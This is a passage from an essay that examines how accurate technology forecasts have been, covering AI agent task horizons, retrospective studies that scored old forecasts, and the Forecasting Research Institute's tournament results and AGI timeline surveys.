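| 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task but not much more reliable on short ones, so the same data give some support to both Naam and the AI Futures Project. The 80% figures are less certain because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

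Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may give them harder ones as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but to do so it has to leave out most of what makes office work difficult.

If the slower trend continues, with the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubling every five months, OpenAI's agents should complete half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by about May 2027. OpenAI has published two such reports in three months, and if it keeps publishing them, anyone will be able to check this prediction.

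## What scored forecasts of technology show

Most technology forecasts never get a check as simple as the one OpenAI's next reports will provide, but a few researchers have gone back to old forecasts, some from the 1960s, and counted how many came true. If base rates and past trends are a good guide to particular technologies, forecasters who relied on them should have been right more often.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

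*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked predictions made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including NASA studies, United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*, and established what had happened for 435 of them. Of these, 128 were about technology, and most of the others were about population or the economy.

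A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, on either side of that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
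|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend, using figures | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend, without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Extending a trend with figures is the closest of these methods to an outside view, and it did three times as well as asking experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts come from a 1964 RAND Corporation report that was often loosely worded. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The trend forecasts come from three documents with very different records. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 68% of the forecasts succeeded, compared with 43% in a UN study of urban and rural population and 20% in a UN study of agriculture. Results therefore vary as much within one method as between methods, and Mullins may largely have measured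 how good each document was.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this, because she assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. The experts succeeded less than 21% of the time, but the shortfall was too small to rule out bad luck.

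In Mullins's results, ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest forecasts did only slightly better than guessing. Success rates were similar across time spans, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for anything longer. But the 30% rule lets a ten-year forecast miss by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. By Mullins's model of guessing, a random date would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty.

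An earlier study by members of the same team, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered only technology. It found that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when an event would happen, while experts were best at judging whether it would happen at all. The second finding doesn't hold in Mullins's later data, where about a third of the expert forecasts had come true, on time or not, compared with two-thirds of the forecasts from numerical trends.

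### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better record. Both were senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with at least four scoring each one, and the average was 0.76.

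Most of the difference from Mullins's 35% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if any developed country had a tested, working system by 2020, even if armies had not widely adopted it. A weapon predicted in 1996 for 2020 that appeared in 2005 would count as a success under this rule, but would fail under Mullins's because it arrived too early. Kott and Perconti also offered a more generous measure, which counted a statement as right if it pointed to research that was still active and promising, even if the weapon itself didn't exist yet. By that measure, 89% of the statements were right.

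The study did not count technologies that the five sources did not mention, which it describes as a profound limitation. It also does not compare the sources with one another, partly because a novelist isn't trying to be accurate, so it can't show which way of forecasting worked.

Sensors, electronic warfare and command systems were easier to forecast than weapons, armour and vehicles, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.65 respectively. Albright (2002) found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to computing's steadily rising capabilities and falling costs, which already gave forecasters a trend to follow in 1967.

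That is the best support for the outside view in these old records, and it fits the case of solar panels, where decades of prices made a useful forecast possible. But Albright proposed the explanation after seeing the results. A computer engineer in 1967 would also have known why circuits were getting smaller, so a forecast that matched the trend may have drawn on that knowledge as well as the trend itself.

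### What a score needs

Muehlhauser hoped that such records would help him judge how far to trust long-range forecasts. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concluded that we can learn little of value from these records, including the study he had commissioned from Mullins.

Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer qualifies. Even a precise forecast can be right or wrong depending on how the scorer interprets it. A 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2005. Mullins treated forecasts as claims about when something would first happen and allowed this one until 2008, so it counts as a success. As a forecast of the level in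 2000, it overstated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter.

Muehlhauser had other complaints:

- Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can compare their confidence with their results.
- There was usually nothing to compare a forecast with, such as a simple extension of the trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.
- In many cases nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, which gave their authors little reason to be careful.
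- Very few studies were designed to show what made one forecast more accurate than another.

One remedy for vague wording is to name a judge in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus once asked whether two groups claiming a new kind of nuclear reaction would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide and three physicists to break a tie. This method makes almost any claim testable, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

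Famous predictions about AI have the same problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed a scheme for classifying AI predictions and applied it to five, including the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. In *AI prediction case study 2*, they classed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI as partly an outside view.

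In the 1960s, Dreyfus noticed that work on translation, game playing and problem solving kept starting with quick successes and then stalling, and he expected the pattern to continue. His score depends on whether we read this as a forecast about the programs of his day or about what digital computers could ever do. The narrower forecast did well, because progress in several of those fields slowed badly over the next decade, but the broader one has done poorly. His reference class of stalled projects supports only the narrower forecast, since all of those projects used similar methods.

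Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that experts' predicted dates for AI are unreliable, and that models do better than expert judgment. They drew these conclusions from five chosen cases, which is a small sample, but noted that the finding about dates agrees with earlier research on experts.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided several of these problems by writing its questions in advance and waiting to see what happened. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project.

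Most questions in those earlier tournaments looked only one to six months ahead. Superforecasters had been about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, which gave some reason to hope that their skill would extend to longer-range questions. The new tournament asked about outcomes from a couple of years away to the end of the century.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with 172 questions and four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to explain their forecasts well, whichever method they had used.

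*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI experts generally expected certain AI capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did, and thought very large economic growth was more likely.

The forecasts of spending on AI training show the superforecasters' caution more clearly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that spending would grow by 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6–11% and the experts' 6–20%. The superforecasters also started from a lower figure, $35 million. Even growing at their fastest rate from 2022, spending would not pass $100 million until about 2032. GPT-4 had already cost more than that by early 2023.

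The computing power used for training had been growing very quickly for years, so forecasting growth of 6–11% meant forecasting that the boom was nearly over. The forecasters seem to have reasoned from how booms usually end, though we can't tell from the numbers alone how each person reached them.

### How the first questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions, including one on the olympiad gold that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on.

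| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Adding up the four questions, the experts gained

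$$\log_2\left(\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25.0}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\right)\approx 6\text{ bits}$$

over the superforecasters. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but they aren't. Language models improved faster than expected, and this one surprise affected all four results. It is closer to one large miss than to four.

On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters came closer on both measures, but their forecast for carbon capture was still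 32 times the actual amount.

In all six cases, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate where technology moved slowly and less accurate where it moved fast. Someone who made the experts' forecasts more cautious would have had the same pattern of successes and failures, so the pattern is weak evidence that the superforecasters were especially skilled at forecasting technology.

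Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared everyone's forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

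This is the tournament's most direct evidence about the outside view, because we know exactly how each rule makes its forecasts and neither uses knowledge of mechanisms. People who had months to think and discuss, and were rewarded for being right, did no better on average than a line through past data. But the choice of questions favoured the rules. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which the institute gave as part of the reason the rules did well. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI test scores, even though it did well on average.

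The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### Later forecasts for general AI

The institute has since set up a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from that April and May. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

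Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combined with the 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, that gives very roughly a 40% chance by mid-century. Superforecasters were more cautious about AI in 2022, but they no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

The panel's dates are still far later than those of the AI Futures Project, which expects AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. Different definitions explain part of the gap, because AI could take over research at one company long before it outperformed the best lawyers and managers. But in another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, experts are still making the mistake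 they made in 2022, even though many of them presumably know about it.

### Two outside views that disagreed

Nobody can tell whether the superforecasters' misses on AI count against the outside view, because the tournament didn't ask anyone to use a single method. People often associate superforecasting with base rates, but superforecasters also follow the news, extend trends, listen to experts and think about causes. A low probability for olympiad gold could have come from a base rate, a mistaken view of how language models work or unfamiliarity with the field.

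The outside view also supported conflicting predictions, depending on which reference class a forecaster chose. For AI in 2022, the generalization that new technologies usually take longer than their supporters expect was a reason to predict modest test scores, while the generalization that measured trends usually continue for a few years was a reason to predict higher ones.

Direct air capture shows the advantage of basing forecasts on past results. Plants captured about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, and a forecast of no change by 2024 would have been nearly exact. A forecast of 0.60 million tonnes for 2024 must have relied on plants that were still unfinished. Flyvbjerg's remedy for railway budgets, which is to base estimates on the outcomes of similar past projects, would have helped here too.

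In hindsight, forecasters should have used the history of delayed projects to predict carbon capture and the recent trend in test scores to predict AI. To make that choice in 2022, they needed a reason to think that AI was already improving in a way that would last, while carbon capture existed mostly as plans. Data could supply part of that reason, since AI had a series of rising results and carbon capture had hardly any results. The rest would have to come from knowledge of the technologies.

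A better test would give several groups of forecasters the same questions and randomly assign each group a method. Buehler and colleagues did something similar with students, but over the days it takes to finish a computer assignment rather than the years it takes to develop a technology. Fye and Mullins recorded the method behind each forecast, but forecasters used different methods for different questions. It would be easier to sort the written arguments from the 2022 tournament by whether they start from a base rate, a trend or a mechanism, then compare the forecasters' scores on the same question. That couldn't prove that a method caused the better scores, because better forecasters might prefer that method.

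The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One will be settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits over the superforecasters if he says it does, while the superforecasters will gain only about 0.12 bits over the experts if he doesn't.
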